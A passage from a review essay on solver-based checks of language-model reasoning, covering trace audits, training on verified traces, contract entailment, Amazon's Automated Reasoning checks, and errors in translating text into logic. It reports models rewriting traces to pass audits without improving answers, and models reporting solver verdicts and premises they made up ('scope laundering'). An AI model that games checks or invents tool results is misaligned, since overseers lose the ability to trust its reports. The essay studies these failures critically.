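After receiving this feedback, the model rewrote all three traces, and they passed. It dropped the remark about eating and the legal caveat. In the drug example, it replaced the contradictory step with one about Cx43, but the printed premises still conflict. According to them, every macromolecule can pass through Cx43 channels, those channels are connexin hemichannels, and anything that passes through a hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons, which is less than any macromolecule weighs. These premises can all be true only if there are no macromolecules or no Cx43 channels. The solver reports no contradiction because the premises don't state that both exist.

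Feedback raised the pass rates to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The feedback apparently helped the model write traces that pass but did little to help it answer the questions.

### Sending the model back

VeriCoT audits a trace after the model has finished it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, audit each step as the model writes it, and make the model try again if the step fails. (This is a different Hu from the one behind the car-wash example.) Their prompt tells the model to list the premises for each step, any background knowledge it relies on, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step and judges its premises, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. Each step then receives a score:

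score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable, and everything is consistent, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation keeps failing. If the solver neither proves nor refutes the conclusion, verification is α, a number between 0 and 1.

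Suppose that λ and α are both 0.5, and that a model is reasoning about the office:

- "Dana is an auditor, so she is an employee" uses real premises and follows from them, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
- "Eli is on the night list, so he is an employee" uses a real premise, but the solver can neither prove nor refute the conclusion. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
- "Eli is an auditor, so he is an employee" follows from an invented premise. It scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

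A step needs a score of at least 0.8 to pass, so only the first would. If α were 0.7, the second would score 0.85 and also pass. Hu and colleagues give partial credit because a step may be correct but too hard for the solver. That makes sense when the solver runs out of time, but their definition also covers steps that the premises leave undetermined, which are hallucinated inferences. It would be better to distinguish timeouts from undetermined steps, as Ganguly and colleagues do.

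The average score of the trace so far must also be at least 0.5. If a step fails, the model gets feedback and up to two more attempts. If those fail too, the highest-scoring candidate is accepted anyway, so a finished trace can still contain steps that failed the audit.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight question sets. On average across the models, the share of unverified steps fell by about 15 percentage points and accuracy rose by about three. The individual results vary widely. (In the table, e-SNLI asks how one sentence bears on another.)

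| Model and question set | Correct answers, ordinary trace | Correct answers, LogicTrack | Unverified steps, ordinary trace | Unverified steps, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, ProofWriter | 100% | 99.5% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 79.3% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SARA | 77.9% | 77.2% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 54.3% | 79.9% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
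| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 61.9% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, e-SNLI | 22.5% | 21.7% | 38.5% | 11.2% |

GPT-5-nano answered all of its roughly 200 ProofWriter questions correctly even though about a quarter of its steps were unverified. Probably few of those steps were errors that affected the answer, since many such errors should have made at least a few answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, answered only about a fifth of e-SNLI questions correctly, even though almost 90% of its steps passed with LogicTrack. Random guessing among the three labels would do better, so the problem probably lay in how the model turned its reasoning into an answer.

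LogicTrack reduced Gemini's unverified steps on FOLIO by almost two thirds, but Gemini's accuracy fell slightly. The percentages fit a test of 116 questions, which would make the difference two answers. Most of the steps that LogicTrack replaced therefore can't have been errors that made Gemini answer incorrectly. LogicTrack increased Gemini's share of unverified steps on three of the eight question sets, including the tax questions.

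The fall in unverified steps is also partly a result of using the same kind of check to select the steps and then to grade them. Accuracy is a more independent measure, but the solver doesn't account for all of the improvement in it. When Hu and colleagues used only the fidelity score on the tax questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0%, while its share of unverified steps rose from 32.6% to 37.2%. Adding the solver brought accuracy to 73.2%. Some of the gain may come from letting the model try again.

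### Unverified steps and invalid steps

A step is invalid if its conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. It is unverified if the audit has not shown that the conclusion follows. A perfectly good step can remain unverified for several reasons:

- The auditor can't translate it, or writes faulty code.
- It relies on an assumption that any reader would accept, but the auditor didn't find it.
- The solver runs out of time.
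- It isn't an inference at all, but a plan or a caveat.

A trace that contains no reasoning can count as entirely unverified. On QASC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered without writing any steps, so Hu and colleagues record 100% of its steps as unverified, although 87.7% of its answers were correct.

The audits of ordinary text give little idea of what share of unverified steps a solver has shown to be wrong. Feng and colleagues found that ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. The solver hasn't refuted those steps, though some may be false. Hu and colleagues count refuted steps, undecided steps and failed translations together as unverified, so their figure of 24.6% for GPT-5-nano is only an upper limit on the share that the solver refuted.

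The share of invalid steps is much clearer in logic grid puzzles, where clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and with which pet. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps in six traces that ended in wrong solutions. The solver could read 192 of these steps and found that 131 were valid and the other 61 were all contradictions.

This had to happen because each puzzle has a single solution. Every claim about the grid is either true in that solution, and so entailed by the clues, or false in it, and so contradicted by them. A step that doesn't follow from the clues is therefore false. In a text about employees or drug delivery, which leaves many things open, a step may fail to follow and still be true.

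For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators examined 200 solutions to difficult maths problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and marked 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) as incorrect. This is close to some of the unverified shares in LogicTrack, but an annotator who marks a step as incorrect has found an error in it, whereas an auditor may leave a step unverified because of its own limitations.

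### Training on audited traces

Researchers have also used these audits to train models. The simplest method is to collect traces that passed and train another model to imitate them. Feng and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, using traces written by Claude. Qwen's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly chosen traces left it at 47.3%. However, traces that pass are also more likely to have correct answers, so the audit may have helped mainly by filtering out wrong answers.

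Hu and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 traces, many of which contained a rejected step, a special marker for going back, and a corrected step. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over the eight question sets rose from 55% to 68%. They conclude that the models learned part of the step-by-step checking, but Llama's share of unverified steps was 42% before training and about 43% after.

One of their examples suggests that the trained models also learned something other than logical checking. The premises state that Sally is a yumpus and that no yumpus is opaque, and the question is whether Sally is bitter. The model wrote that Sally is not opaque, then went back and replaced that step, which was valid but didn't help answer the question.

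### Rewarding new deductions

Ali and colleagues designed their method, SPRING, to reward steps that are both valid and useful. A model that earned points for every valid step could collect them by repeating itself, so SPRING gives credit only for "novel" steps. A novel step must follow from the clues and the rules of the puzzle, but not from the rules alone or from the rules together with the steps already accepted. It also must not merely restate a clue.

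Suppose a puzzle has three houses, and its clues are that Bob's house serves tea and that house 2 serves tea. "Bob lives in house 2" is novel. If the model then adds "Bob does not live in house 3", the step is valid but not novel, because it follows from the previous step and the rule that each person has one house. "Bob lives in house 1, 2 or 3" follows from the rules alone, and "Bob lives in house 1" is a contradiction.

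During training, the reward is

reward = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

"Parsed" is 1 if a program can read the output, and "format" is 1 if the trace has the required layout. Consistency measures whether the final solution is compatible with the steps. The process part counts only if the model's own translation of the clues contains no contradictions.

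A correct solution with full marks for everything else and no contradictions scores 0.85 + 0.70 = 1.55. A wrong solution with equally good reasoning scores 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.60. A correct solution with an inconsistent translation of the clues can still score 0.85. The solution therefore matters more than the reasoning, but among correct solutions, those with better reasoning score higher.

Ali and colleagues tested SPRING on 700 grid puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 24.0% of them before training, 67.3% after the best training that rewarded only the output, and 73.7% with SPRING. Without the novelty reward, it solved 61.4%, so penalizing contradictions without rewarding progress did worse than rewarding only the output. Unsuccessful traces averaged 49 steps and 6.8 contradictions per 100 steps without the novelty reward, compared with nine steps and 0.5 contradictions per 100 with the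 full reward.

The full method produced a new kind of failure. Even in traces that ended in a wrong solution, 99% of the steps that the solver could read were valid. On the largest puzzles, with at least 24 cells to fill in, the model solved only 20.4% and made about two novel deductions per puzzle. It seems to have written a few sound steps and then guessed most of the grid. If so, the hallucinated inference is in the final solution, and an audit of the steps alone won't find it.

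The consistency reward does little to prevent this, because it only requires the solution to be compatible with the steps and the rules, and a short trace rules out few solutions. The solver could catch the error by also testing the finished grid against the clues, if the model had translated the clues correctly.

### Answers with a solver's certificate

Ganguly and colleagues trained their models, called Sequent-Prover, to use the solver while reasoning. The model writes a Z3 program, reads the result, corrects the program if necessary, and decides when to answer. If Z3 returns "unsat" for consistent premises combined with the negation of a claim, this proves that the claim follows from the premises as the model translated them.

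Of 14,307 traces written by DeepSeek-V4 Flash, 10,785 were kept as good examples. To qualify, a trace had to reach the right answer and include a substantial program for which Z3 returned a verdict. The program also had to mention at least a quarter of the problem's significant words, which excluded programs that had little to do with the question. A second round of training used traces with a right answer but weak use of the solver as examples of what to avoid.

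Across 37 benchmarks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest model had less room to improve and went from 99.1% to 99.5%.

Before training, the smallest model answered correctly and made substantial use of the solver in 76.5% of its attempts. In about another 9%, it answered correctly but the solver had not meaningfully checked the answer. After training, at least 90.2% of attempts were both correct and substantially solver-based, even when the model had only two rounds of work.

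The models also obtained more proofs. The share of solver calls that returned "unsat" rose from 12.3% to 35.3% for the smallest model and from 25.0% to 49.1% for the largest. Ganguly and colleagues count a right answer as backed by a certificate if the trace includes substantial use of the solver and at least one "unsat". But this measure doesn't require that the "unsat" came from testing the negation of the final answer, or that the premises in that program were consistent, so it may count some answers that the solver didn't prove.

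The measure also does not suit undetermined claims, which require two "sat" results. A model may therefore do everything right and correctly answer "unknown" without ever obtaining an "unsat".

The smallest model did much better when trained on complete traces than on final answers alone, reaching 58.5% accuracy on five hard benchmarks after the first round of training, compared with 40.7%. Dropping the requirement for substantial programs lowered accuracy only slightly, to 58.3%. A program can also mention most of the words in a problem and still misstate the problem, and Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a translation keeps the original meaning.

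## Checks on contracts and company rules

Contracts and staff handbooks depend heavily on unstated assumptions, so a solver given only the text will find it can't determine many claims that a lawyer would accept. A model that accepts them too may have hallucinated an inference, or it may have read the document the way people normally do.

### Confidentiality agreements, relabelled

Wang and colleagues measured this gap with ContractNLI, a public dataset based on 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement with a claim about it, and the original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. They relabelled 400 examples using the solver's definitions and told annotators not to rely on legal knowledge or common business practice.

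| Original label | New label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Undetermined | 71 |
| Contradicted | Undetermined | 18 |
| Undetermined | Entailed | 14 |
| Undetermined | Contradicted | 4 |
| Entailed | Contradicted | 1 |
| Contradicted | Entailed | 1 |

In one relabelled example, the passage extends the recipient's duties to all disclosed information, whatever "the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The claim is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. A solver treats "conveyed verbally" and "disclosed" as separate predicates, and nothing in the passage connects them. The passage is consistent with speech being a form of disclosure and also with it not being one, so the claim is undetermined. Most people would accept the claim at once, but it depends on the bridging assumption that "speech is a form of disclosure".

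Wang and colleagues also rewrote some claims so they no longer depended on the missing assumption. Here they changed "verbally conveyed" to "recorded" and labelled the new claim entailed. Even this label isn't completely strict, because it holds only if the information in the passage is what the agreement calls "Confidential Information".

Other bridging assumptions are less trivial. One passage lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The claim follows if the agreement states the purpose of every disclosure, but the agreement may not do so. Suppose a company hands over its accounts for a tax review that the agreement never mentions, and the recipient uses them only for that review. The passage allows this use, so the claim is false. The strict labels treat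 this assumption, which a lawyer would want to check, the same as the assumption that speech is a form of disclosure, which nobody would check.

The dataset's size is unclear. Wang and colleagues report 400 relabelled examples and 610 in total with the rewritten claims included, but their published label counts (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 undetermined) add up to 500. They also report that always answering "undetermined" would score 48%, which matches 295 out of 610 but not 295 out of 500 (59%). If the 500 are all relabelled examples, 210 of them were originally entailed, and about a third of those failed the strict test.

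The labels are also uncertain. Two annotators agreed on 81% of them, and a logician settled the rest. Most disagreements were between entailed and undetermined. The guidelines told annotators to mark ambiguous or badly worded examples as undetermined, so some of the 71 may reflect unclear wording rather than a missing assumption.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

The group compared four methods on this dataset:

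- **Plain classification.** The model reads the annotators' guidelines and picks a label.
- **Structured classification.** The prompt also tells the model to find the relevant clauses, use the same term for the same thing, translate the text into logic and write out the assumptions behind it. The model then picks a label.
- **Model over formulas.** The model translates the text into formulas and gives the verdict it thinks they lead to.
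- **Solver.** Z3 decides from the formulas.

| Model | Plain | Structured | Model over formulas | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Reasoning over formulas beat plain classification for three of the five models, but the structured prompt did worse than the plain one for all five. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy is therefore only partly true. A likely reason for the structured prompt's worse results is that it invites the model to add assumptions, which the plain prompt forbids.

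Accuracy also hides the errors that matter most here. The next table shows the total percentage of the sample in which each method hallucinated an inference, either by calling an undetermined claim entailed or contradicted, or by confusing entailed with contradicted.

| Model | Plain | Structured | Model over formulas | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.6% | 46.2% | 12.0% | 4.8% |
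| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.4% | 33.1% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.3% | 33.0% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.6% | 35.6% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 55.9% | 25.8% | 18.3% |

Most of these errors were undetermined claims that the model labeled as entailed. For Claude, they made up 20.3% of the sample with plain classification, 8.9% when it reasoned over formulas and 3.9% with the solver.

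The solver's accuracy is low partly because the models sometimes wrote code that failed. The models had three chances to repair it. If it still failed, Wang and colleagues marked it invalid and counted it as an error. This happened with 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and none of Claude's. Leaving out invalid programs raises the solver's accuracy from 45% to about 59% for DeepSeek and from 48% to about 57% for Qwen.

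Claude's reported accuracy of 74.5% with the solver is inconsistent with its separate error types, which total 12.0% of the sample and would make the accuracy 88%. For DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen, the error types and invalid programs together are roughly consistent with the reported accuracy. If 88% is correct, the solver was the most accurate method for the strongest model, and that model does not show the trade-off between accuracy and faithful logic that Wang and colleagues describe.

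### Solver verdicts without a solver

When a model reasoned over formulas, Wang and colleagues prompted it to give the result of running the solver. Elsewhere they describe the model as working on the formulas by itself, so it may have had no solver to run. The models reported results anyway. When Wang and colleagues ran Z3 on the formulas, it often returned "undetermined" where the model had reported the claim as entailed or contradicted. They call this scope laundering.

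If the formulas for the passage about disclosure don't link speech to disclosure, but the model reports that the solver found the claim entailed, the model has hallucinated an inference and invented the evidence for it. A reader is more likely to trust the result, because solvers rarely make logical mistakes.

The mismatch rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid programs are excluded, but only 15.6% of its programs were invalid, so the rate should still be at least 37%. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, although every model produced mismatches. A mismatch shows that the reported verdict didn't come from a correct run of the solver, but a match doesn't show that it did.

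The opposite failure was much rarer. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude, the solver correctly found a claim entailed or contradicted but the model missed it.

Fabricated premises are harder to deal with than fabricated verdicts, which are easy to prevent by having ordinary software call the solver and pass on its output. For example, one agreement requires each party to return materials on request, but the formulas for it also included permissions and duties that survive the end of the agreement, none of which were in the passage. A solver would have treated these as given, just as the proof-checking language Lean would accept an axiom that a model had made up.

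### Do models assert too much, or is the test too strict?

The simplest reading of these results is that models assert too much. The plain prompt included an instruction to use only the passage, but the models still treated many undetermined claims as settled. In a case like the tax review, the model's assumption could be false, and the person relying on the answer wouldn't know the model had made one.

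The other reading is that strict entailment rejects inferences that a lawyer rightly accepts. Annotators using ordinary interpretation had labelled the 71 claims entailed, and some evidence suggests that models have learned to read contracts the same way. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot test on the original ContractNLI labels in which Llama 3.3 70B reached 90.2% accuracy and GPT-4o 86.1% with simple prompts. No model in the strict study scored above 68.4% with plain classification. The models and samples differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the change of labels probably explains part of the drop.

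The two readings seem right for different claims. Treating speech as a form of disclosure is harmless, and a checker that objected to it every time would be tiresome to use. The assumption about stated purposes needs a person to confirm it. Wang and colleagues suggest having a solver find the smallest set of extra statements that would settle a claim, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. This would avoid the need to write down all of contract law in advance. They haven't tested this approach, and a solver can only choose among assumptions that a person or model has already written.

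A formal check can also accept a conclusion that misleads readers. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example that starts from the premise that tariffs for France will go up 10%. A solver accepts the conclusion "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", because the premise means the tariffs will go up whatever happens to interest rates. But many readers would take "if" as "only if" and conclude that lower interest rates would prevent the increase.

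Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would infer from a claim, then checking each inference formally. If three out of four inferences follow from the premises, the claim might score 0.75. They also argue that training models to follow strict logic could make them worse at predicting such inferences. Their argument is about fact-checking and rests on examples, with no experiment. A contract checker, unlike a fact-checker of this kind, needs to establish what the text guarantees, even if readers would infer more.

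### Rules with exceptions

Contracts also contain many exceptions. An agreement might forbid the recipient to disclose information, then allow disclosure if a court orders it. If the translator writes both clauses as universal rules, they conflict once a court issues an order, as in the example of birds and penguins. The translator can avoid this by building the exception into the first rule, so that disclosure is forbidden unless there is a court order. But then "the recipient may not disclose this document" is undetermined until someone establishes that there is no order.

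*LOGicalThought* uses a reasoning program called ErgoAI, which lets one rule override another. A general rule applies unless the condition for an exception holds. If the record doesn't mention an exception, ErgoAI therefore treats it as not applying, much as in the closed-world reading. Its conclusions are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them.

The method has several steps:

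1. A language model picks the relevant clauses from the document.
2. It extracts the relationships between the clauses, the facts of the case, and the questions that would settle the claim.
3. It turns these into an ErgoAI program with facts, rules, overriding rules and queries.
4. ErgoAI discards any parts that don't compile and runs the queries.
5. The language model reads the extracted material, the program and any query results, and gives the verdict.

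Nananukul and colleagues tested the method on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of the game Dungeons & Dragons. To make three of the existing tests harder, they had GPT-4o rewrite the claims with negations, "if" and "unless". On average, the method beat the best ordinary prompt for each model and test by 2.9 points, calculated from their results table (their text gives 4.4). On contracts, it helped small models most, raising Mistral 7B from 45.2% to 53.4%. Two reasoning models barely changed on contracts, with o3-mini going from 70.0% to 69.2% and DeepSeek-R1 from 70.1% to 70.2%. On contract claims with exceptions, which the method was designed to handle, it was 0.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary prompt.

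The printed programs suggest one reason for these modest results. ErgoAI can apply exceptions correctly only if the program states the right rules, and some of these programs don't. In the Dungeons & Dragons example, the rulebook forbids a creature to end its move willingly in an occupied space. The claim is that Nyssa may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is 0. The generated program includes a rule that any creature with a speed above 0 can do this, which essentially restates the claim and contradicts the rulebook. The only query is for Nyssa's speed, so ErgoAI never tests the claim. In the tax example, the program's rule for a clause about stepparents instead describes an aunt or uncle.

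### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a checker in which a solver gives the final verdict. A company uploads a document, such as its leave policy, and language models turn it into variables and rules. A variable might be the number of months someone has worked there, and a rule might be that a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave. The system also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. It links each rule to the statements behind it so that staff can review the rule.

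When a chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they qualify for parental leave and the chatbot says yes, the premises are "full-time" and "18 months", and the claim is "eligible". A solver then compares the claim with the rules. According to AWS, variable descriptions matter most for a good translation. If the description of the service variable doesn't include converting years to months, the system may not translate "2 years" correctly.

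The table gives the possible results, with examples mostly adapted from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

| Result | Meaning in terms of the three verdicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Entailed by the rules and the stated facts | One year's service earns parental leave, and someone with 18 months is told they qualify. |
| Invalid | Contradicted | Parental leave requires a year's service, and someone with three months is told they qualify. |
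| Satisfiable | Undetermined | Parental leave requires a year's service and form HR-101, and someone with two years is told they qualify. |
| Impossible | No verdict, because the premises are inconsistent | An employee says they are both full-time and part-time. |
| Ambiguous translation | No verdict, because the translations disagree too much | "Can they take leave?", with no indication of who "they" are |
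| Too complex | No verdict, because the input exceeds the processing limits | A very long answer with hundreds of connected claims |
| No translation | No verdict on the parts that don't fit the policy's variables | A question about the weather |

In the example with form HR-101, the bridging assumption is that the employee has submitted the form. Feng and colleagues designed VeriCoT to search for such assumptions, but Amazon's checker doesn't add them itself. It returns one scenario in which the employee has submitted the form and one in which they haven't, and the company's software can then ask the employee which is true.

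The table's wording of the invalid example is more careful than the documentation's. The original rule is "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave", and AWS calls the answer to the employee with three months of service invalid. Read strictly, that rule leaves the eligibility of people with less than a year's service undetermined, so the result should be satisfiable. The answer is invalid only when "if" is read as "only if", the reading that Chan and colleagues describe. A company that wants the solver to reject such answers needs a rule that explicitly excludes newer staff.

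A valid result also covers only what the system translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. Suppose the policy accepts late work with a doctor's note and has a variable for having a note, but none for whether it is genuine. The translation then records that the student has a note but omits that it is fake, so the solver correctly concludes that the claim follows. The system will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, which AWS advises customers to treat as a warning. The checker only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to act on them.

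### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither announcement defines accuracy or names a test. The closest published result is in a paper by the team that built the checker, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, who report more than 99% "soundness":

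soundness = 1 − (wrong "valid" results ÷ all decisions)

A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The table shows results on one test of 1,131 valid answers and 558 others. The judges are language models that decide directly whether an answer is correct.

| Checker | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Soundness | Ordinary accuracy | Share of approvals that were wrong |
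|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's, two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 43.5% | 6.8% |
| Amazon's, without repeated translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% | 7.3% |
| A judge that checks spans of text | 798 | 85 | 95.0% | 75.3% | 9.6% |

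At its default setting, which is the strictest, Amazon's checker approved only 15% of the valid answers. It also wrongly approved far fewer answers than the judges did, mainly because it approved so few overall. A customer who sees "valid" probably cares more about the share of approvals that were wrong, shown in the last column. That share was about one in 18 for Amazon's checker and one in 14 for Claude, but Amazon's checker made only 10 such errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

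An and colleagues chose soundness because a wrong approval in finance or healthcare can be expensive, and a company can send unapproved answers to a person. That is reasonable, but the system missed 85% of the correct responses on this test, so the phrase "99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" will mislead most readers into thinking it recognises nearly all of them.

The solver has advantages that these numbers don't measure. It identifies the rules behind a verdict, and for undetermined claims it produces scenarios that anyone can check. In one of the paper's examples, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay part of the price with discounted credits, but doing so caps the senior discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether they can visit in the low season, and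 the chatbot answers no.

Without credits, the price is $37.50 × 0.60 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is over the budget. With credits, it is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total is then $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is just within the budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the chatbot's answer, while Amazon's checker found it satisfiable and returned a scenario for each case.

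Even this verdict seems too lenient. The visitor asked whether they *can* get in, and they can, by buying credits, so the chatbot's answer is wrong. The formalization treats the purchase as an unknown fact about the visitor instead of a choice open to them, which is why the answer is labeled undetermined rather than contradicted.

### Making a language model a better judge

Since judges approve many more correct answers, another approach is to keep the language model as judge and improve its procedure. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, prompt a model to check a claim against a source text in three steps:

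1. Split the claim into smaller claims.
2. For each one, look for evidence in the source and label it entailed, contradicted or neutral.
3. Accept the whole claim only if every part is entailed.

One example is the claim that charity can be wrong when it is done with the wrong intentions and when it perpetuates dependency. The model finds support for the part about dependency but not for the part about intentions, so it rejects the whole claim.

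The group tested this on model-written text from ClaimVerify (claims to verify), LFQA (long answers to questions) and TofuEval (summaries). Each cell shows accuracy with an ordinary prompt, then with CLATTER.

| Reasoning model | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 67.4% → 72.4% | 79.8% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6% → 75.6% | 80.6% → 84.4% | 71.2% → 77.0% |
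| o4-mini | 73.2% → 80.2% | 85.8% → 86.8% | 80.2% → 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% → 76.2% | 85.8% → 84.0% | 78.4% → 80.4% |

These reasoning models gained 3.76 points on average. Four models without reasoning training gained about half that, and all four got worse on summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only one point on average, so newer models may need the instructions less.

Splitting the claim did little by itself. When Eliav and colleagues added the steps one at a time, average accuracy over the three datasets went from 74.1% to 73.3% with splitting, then to 75.0% with the three labels and 76.4% with the search for evidence. The three labels helped even though the final answer is only "supported" or "not supported", perhaps because deciding whether the source contradicts a claim or doesn't address it makes the model read the source more carefully.

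Two of the paper's authors also read reasoning traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 for 40 claims. The models handled the evidence correctly, including recognising when there was none, for about 70% of the smaller claims with the ordinary prompt and 97% or more with CLATTER. The sample is small, but the large improvement fits the gain from the evidence step.

The procedure assumes that a claim is a list of facts joined by "and". A model that split "Eli is an employee or a contractor" would reject it, although the office premises entail it. Splitting can also hide a contradiction. "Eli is both an employee and a contractor" is impossible under the premises, but each half is undetermined, so the whole claim would be neutral under CLATTER's rules. CLATTER would still reject the claim, but a company that asks the customer for more information whenever a claim is undetermined would do so here, even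 though no answer could make the claim true.

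## How the checks themselves go wrong

A formalization is faithful if the formulas keep the meaning of the sentences. When it isn't, even a solver that makes no logical mistakes can approve a hallucinated inference or reject a sound one.

### Two bad translations of the office premises

Suppose the premises are that every auditor is an employee, no employee is a contractor, and Dana is an auditor. These entail that Dana is not a contractor. If a model translates the first premise backwards, as ∀x (Employee(x) → Auditor(x)), the solver can no longer derive that Dana is an employee, so it reports the conclusion as undetermined. The same error also lets a hallucinated inference pass the check. The original premises leave "every employee is an auditor" undetermined, but the solver accepts it because the mistranslation has made it a premise.

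Next, suppose the model gets that premise right but translates the "or" in the third premise as "and":

∀x (NightList(x) → (Employee(x) ∧ Contractor(x)))

Eli is on the night list, so he must be both an employee and a contractor, which the second premise rules out. No situation fits these premises, and any claim now follows from them, including one about a bicycle:

1. Eli is a contractor, by the mistranslated premise.
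2. So Eli is a contractor or owns a bicycle, because adding an alternative to a true statement keeps it true.
3. Eli is not a contractor, because he is an employee and no employee is a contractor.
4. So Eli owns a bicycle.

A checker that relies only on refutation accepts a claim when adding its negation to the premises produces a contradiction. If the premises already contradict each other, the checker will pass every claim along with its negation, because contradictory premises entail every statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion.

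Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by testing the premises on their own first. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes the same test. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) use much the same method. They replace the conclusion with "False", a statement that is never true, and run a theorem prover on it. If the prover finds a proof, the axioms contradict each other. They may still be contradictory if it finds none, because it may have missed the proof.

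This test can't detect the reversed premise, since the premises are still consistent with it. It can even fail to detect the "and". Without the premise that Eli is on the night list, the mistranslated premises are all true in an office where nobody is on the list. The solver would report no problem, even though the premises would entail that the list is empty. A checker could also test whether each group named in the rules can have a member.

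### Kinds of translation error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into four categories. The table applies most of them to the office example.

| Category | Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective | "And" for "or" in the night-list rule | Every claim passes |
| | Wrong direction | "Every employee is an auditor" for "every auditor is an employee" | "Dana is not a contractor" becomes undetermined |
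| | Wrong quantifier | "Some auditor is an employee" for "every auditor is an employee" | "Dana is not a contractor" becomes undetermined |
| | Wrong negation | "Every employee is a contractor" for "no employee is a contractor" | "Dana is a contractor" becomes entailed |
| | Wrong entity | "Eli is an auditor" for "Dana is an auditor" | "Eli is an employee" becomes entailed |
| Fabrication | Conclusion as axiom | Adding "Eli is an employee" | "Eli is an employee" becomes entailed |
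| Omission | Missing premise | Leaving out "no employee is a contractor" | "Dana is not a contractor" becomes undetermined |
| | Dropped condition | "Everyone is an employee" for "every auditor is an employee" | "Eli is an employee" becomes entailed |
| Contradiction | Contradictory axioms | Adding "Dana is a contractor" | Every claim passes |

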